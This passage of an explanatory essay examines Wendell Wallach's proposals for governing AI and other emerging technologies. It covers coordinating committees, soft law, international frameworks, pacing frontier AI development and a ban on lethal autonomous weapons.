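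Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Collingridge assumed that early on nobody knows enough to regulate well. In this case some people knew more, but competition gave them a reason not to tell the public.

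## How did Wallach propose to oversee AI and other new technologies?

Wallach's main proposal was a new body to coordinate the people who already oversee a technology. He and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, called it a governance coordinating committee. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that he and Marchant had lamented the pacing problem for years before they asked, over coffee, what they would do about it if they had any influence.

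### The governance coordinating committee

*Coordinating Technology Governance* (Marchant and Wallach, 2015) argues that many groups often oversee a new technology but work separately. When nanotechnology arrived in the United States, federal agencies, universities, standards bodies and campaign groups all worked on its risks. They produced over a dozen voluntary schemes, which nobody reconciled. The committee would coordinate such groups, as a conductor does an orchestra.

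Each technology would have its own committee. The staff would follow research on the technology, collect every rule, code and proposal that applied to it, and look for gaps and contradictions. With drones, for example, they might notice that the aviation regulator was not dealing with privacy. They would also publish reports on which harms were close, which were speculative, and when the technology was about to cross a critical threshold. They would not do original research or take over any regulator's powers.

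A steering committee would include people from government, industry, campaign groups, the sciences and the general public. This differs from the usual American practice of asking the National Research Council for a report. The council picks 12 to 20 experts with no direct stake in the issue, who meet partly in private and must reach a consensus. A coordinating committee would work in the open with the interested parties, sometimes hundreds of organisations, and would not expect them all to agree.

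When the staff found a gap, they would have to try soft law first, meaning standards, codes and guidelines that set expectations but that governments do not directly enforce. Wallach liked soft law because people can adopt it quickly and drop it when the technology changes. The committee would ask for binding rules only if it judged that softer measures were impossible or insufficient. By 2019 Wallach had put two steps before soft law, first a technical fix and then self-governance by companies.

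Its obvious weakness is that nobody has to obey it. In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, Wallach and Marchant (2018) proposed several ways to penalize disobedience. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat it as deception when a company publicly commits to a code and then ignores it. Courts can use a widely accepted standard to decide whether a company was careless. Governments and large firms can refuse to buy products that fall short, and insurers can refuse to cover them. Journals and funding agencies can turn away researchers who break the rules. The committee would bring these parties together and get them to use the same standards.

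### One system, step by step

Wallach and Marchant wanted an international meeting to start with opaque AI systems and decide what testing they need and where nobody should use them. For example, a hospital might use a neural network to rank emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor, even though nobody can say exactly why it puts one patient above another.

The committee's staff would first find out what existing regulators and laws already cover. They might learn that a medical regulator checks the program before sale and that privacy law protects the patients' records, but that nobody tests the program again after an update. An update could then make it rank elderly patients with chest pain too low. Each hospital might see only two or three cases and attribute them to bad luck.

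The staff would then ask whether engineers can solve the problem. The companies could record every ranking and let doctors overrule the program, which would help, although busy doctors might rarely overrule it. The next step would be self-governance, and most of the companies would promise to retest after each update. The committee would then bring in hospitals, insurers and patient groups to turn that promise into a shared standard, with independent tests and a common register of errors. Hospitals would agree to buy only programs that meet the standard. If a company signed up and then skipped the tests, the FTC could take action.

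One company never signs and sells a cheaper program to hospitals that can't afford the others. It hasn't deceived anyone, because it never made a promise. The committee would then recommend a law requiring testing, but it would have no power to pass one.

If the committee gave each of the three softer remedies a year, it would go to legislators only after three years, when a company that updates its program every three months would be on its twelfth update. Marchant and Wallach's rule lets the committee skip a softer remedy if it judges that the remedy won't work, but a committee that depends on the companies' cooperation may be slow to reach that judgement.

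### Who would pay, and why would companies comply?

Marchant and Wallach thought funding was probably the hardest practical question. They suggested legislation, a private foundation, or a mix of public and industry money, as at the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers fund together. They were wary of relying on industry money alone. An earlier body, the International Council on Nanotechnology, had relied mainly on fees of $50,000 a year from industry members, and some campaign groups were reluctant to join it.

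They had no fixed method for appointing people either. They hoped that respected figures, such as retired leaders from industry, government or the military, would make founding a committee a personal mission. They saw a circular problem, since a committee needs credibility to gain influence and influence to gain credibility.

They also expected some readers to find the idea "hopelessly naive". They replied that governments do carry out complicated solutions once they recognise the need, though too often only after a tragedy. This defence is awkward because the proposed body is meant to act before a tragedy happens.

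They argued that companies would join to learn which products the public will accept before investing in them. The committee could also warn an industry that the alternative to governing itself would be a more bureaucratic law. The warning might work well, but only while companies believe that legislators are ready to pass such a law.

A race between companies is harder to restrain. Two AI companies might both prefer to spend six months testing their next models, but whichever waits alone will fall behind. A standard helps if each can see that the other is complying, and if cheating would hurt a company more than help it. A boycott could hurt the company with the hospital program because it needs customers and insurance, but a rich AI company that keeps its strongest model for its own research needs neither. The FTC's power to punish broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise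 less.

Wallach expected competition to continue. He told the Future of Life Institute that it was good for innovation, but that without some coordination "we're all damned". He and Marchant had already proposed an international committee, complemented by national and regional ones, because AI's risks cross borders.

### The Congress and the Carnegie framework

Wallach recalled in 2019 that whenever he described the committee, people told him it was a great idea and that somebody should do it. Nobody did, so he helped to organise the International Congress for the Governance of AI, which he hoped would lead to a similar body. The Congress was to meet in Prague in April 2020, where governments, companies, researchers and people from poorer countries would debate proposals from a series of preparatory workshops and vote on which to pursue. The series included workshops in Brussels, Stanford,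 London, New Delhi and New York. GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020) covers the one in Brussels.

Six weeks before the meeting, the organisers cancelled it because of the pandemic. According to ICGAI, the Congress's own website, they held smaller online events in 2021 instead, and their main product was a proposal for a Global Governance Network for AI. ICGAI's *Events* describes an opening session on cooperation between existing initiatives and a second on including more of the world. The Congress did not create an institution. Wallach says that a UN panel on digital cooperation that he advised drew on his research when it recommended a "network of networks".

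His next attempt followed the arrival of generative AI. Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) grew out of two expert workshops the council organised with the standards arm of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body. Its main proposal was a Global AI Observatory, which would publish an annual report and keep registers of harmful incidents, new applications, the testing history of AI systems, and the origins of their data and code. A neutral technical organisation would identify the most widely accepted rules, and another body would have limited powers to enforce global standards. The framework also called for certification and free auditing tools. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) described the observatory in more detail and argued that serious regulation would need one first.

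The observatory was a descendant of the coordinating committee, which Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen listed among earlier proposals for something similar in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*. In 2015 Wallach and Marchant had treated binding law as a last resort. Now he and his co-authors wanted binding international law on AI, with someone to enforce it, and offered soft law as something to build on in the meantime. This is a more convincing position on a race between powerful companies and states, though it depends on the governments whose slowness first led him to soft law.

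Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023) records that the Council sent the framework to the UN's technology envoy in September 2023. Governments built some institutions over the next year. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* mentions a network of AI safety institutes, a binding Council of Europe convention, and a 2024 UN agreement that started a scientific panel on AI. The panel could do some of the observatory's work, but that doesn't show that the framework led to it. Marchant and Wallach's original complaint about too many uncoordinated overseers also applies to the new bodies. Wallach had already counted more than 53 lists of AI principles in 2019.

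### Slowing down

Marchant and Wallach compared technology to an economy, which can stagnate or overheat, and wanted the committee to help adjust the pace. This would sometimes mean speeding up research with shared funding or test methods, and at other times dealing with a technology's social problems before products went on sale.

In the 2019 interview, Wallach gave the example of the roughly 1.7 million long-haul truck drivers in the United States. If self-driving trucks replaced them over ten years, about 14,000 a month would need other work. He thought a country might reasonably slow the replacement if the trucks were only slightly more efficient than the drivers. One way would be a sliding tax, with higher rates on the profits of companies that cut many jobs.

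In November 2026, two leading AI companies addressed the pace of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit.

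Both ideas resemble Wallach's scheme, though neither company necessarily got its idea from him. Both are voluntary and are meant to take effect before a disaster, and OpenAI's limits resemble the thresholds that a coordinating committee would watch for. But Anthropic chose the length of its own delay and can end it at any time. A delay at one company may also achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

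OpenAI's proposal is closer to what Wallach wanted, since it would apply to several companies at once. The companies would need a common measure of model capability, and they already disagree about which to use. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

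An independent committee could choose the measure and publish the results. The Carnegie framework held that companies should have no final role in setting or enforcing norms. But the committee would have to test models that the companies have not released, and soft law gives it no right to access them.

### Engineering for responsibility

Wallach put technical fixes first among his remedies and gave them a chapter in *A Dangerous Master*. Howard (2021), in *Main Themes in Chapters 12 and 13*, lists the chapter's subjects as kill switches, value-sensitive engineering, moral machines, and resilience. A kill switch lets someone stop the system. Value-sensitive engineers design for values such as privacy from the start, and Wallach and Marchant suggested putting ethicists on design teams to help. Moral machines have functional morality. Resilience engineers accept that a complex system will sometimes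 fail, and try to make the failures small and easy to recover from.

In a talk in Arizona (*Engineering for Responsibility*, 2013), Wallach appealed to companies' own interests. He argued that robots sensitive to ethical considerations would open new markets, while robots that ignore people's laws and values would lead to demands for regulation.

Wallach did not treat more automation as the answer to every accident. In December 1999 a Global Hawk, an American military drone, landed and then veered off the runway, causing $5.3 million of damage. Its operators had misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. After such an accident, people usually blame the operators and give the machine more autonomy, but the added autonomy can make its behaviour even harder to anticipate.

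Wallach and Marchant also wanted the law to keep some person or company responsible for any harm a machine causes. Manufacturers would then avoid selling systems whose safety they could not guarantee. This gives engineers a strong incentive to make systems safe, but it could keep good products off the market. If self-driving cars killed ten people where human drivers would have killed thirty, a manufacturer liable for all ten deaths might decide not to sell them.

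### Machines that decide to kill

Wallach did not rely on soft law for weapons that select and attack people without a human's approval. In *Terminating the Terminator*, Wallach (2013) called such attacks *mala in se*, evil in themselves, a category that already included rape and the use of biological weapons. He argued that machines lack empathy, cannot reliably tell whom they may attack, and cannot weigh civilian deaths against a military goal. He also argued that handing machines life-and-death decisions is immoral because nobody can hold them responsible.

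Opponents, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, think future machines could behave more ethically in war than soldiers do. Wallach answered that such machines might never exist and that war is the wrong place to test whether they can. Progress in AI since 2013 has weakened the first part of that answer. His point about responsibility is stronger, because even a very accurate machine cannot stand trial. Still, a court could try the commander who sent it, just as it could try one who launched a missile.

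Wallach wanted a person to authorise each attack at the time it is carried out. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), he described a walking robot that carries explosives to a military outpost. While it is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. The commander's order was lawful when it was given, but the robot will kill the patients unless someone checks the target again before the explosion.

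Don Howard raises two further issues in his teaching notes. The first is an argument he lists under Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a ban, that people must not let computers make ethical decisions because morality requires emotion, which computers cannot feel. This conclusion is too broad for Wallach, who thought a robot with functional morality could make some ethical decisions without feelings. His own principle covers only decisions to harm or kill people.

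Howard also asked how anyone could distinguish defensive autonomous weapons from the offensive ones that the Future of Life Institute called for banning in 2015. Wallach conceded that armies might use a defensive weapon to attack. He suggested judging weapons by their targets instead, with an exception for systems that shoot down unmanned incoming missiles, such as Israel's Iron Dome. His suggestion works for missile defence, but it doesn't settle what to do about a gun that guards a border.

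Any ban would also be hard to verify. Engineers can add lethal autonomy to almost any weapon, perhaps with a few lines of code, and remove it before an inspection. Wallach proposed agreeing on the moral principle first and arguing about borderline cases afterwards. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to show that they could control the weapon and would take responsibility for it. He expected states to break the ban, but thought it would still stigmatise the weapons and slow an arms race. He noted that Iraq and Syria had used chemical weapons despite a ban, and that other states had not followed them.

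In 2013 he had asked for two quicker steps, an order from President Obama declaring such attacks illegal under the law of war and a five-year moratorium on deploying the weapons. He warned that the chance to set limits would disappear once arms makers and governments saw short-term advantages in a robot arms race.

On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) presented this as an agreement, while Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, presented it as a failure. Both descriptions are fair, because the countries will work on a text but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. More than 100 states had wanted a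 new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for a binding treaty within a year. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

Wallach had pointed out in 2017 that the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. Supporters of that ban then negotiated a separate treaty, which 162 countries had committed to by the time he wrote. Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons could do the same. But the United States, Russia and China never signed the mine treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out some of the countries best able to build such weapons.
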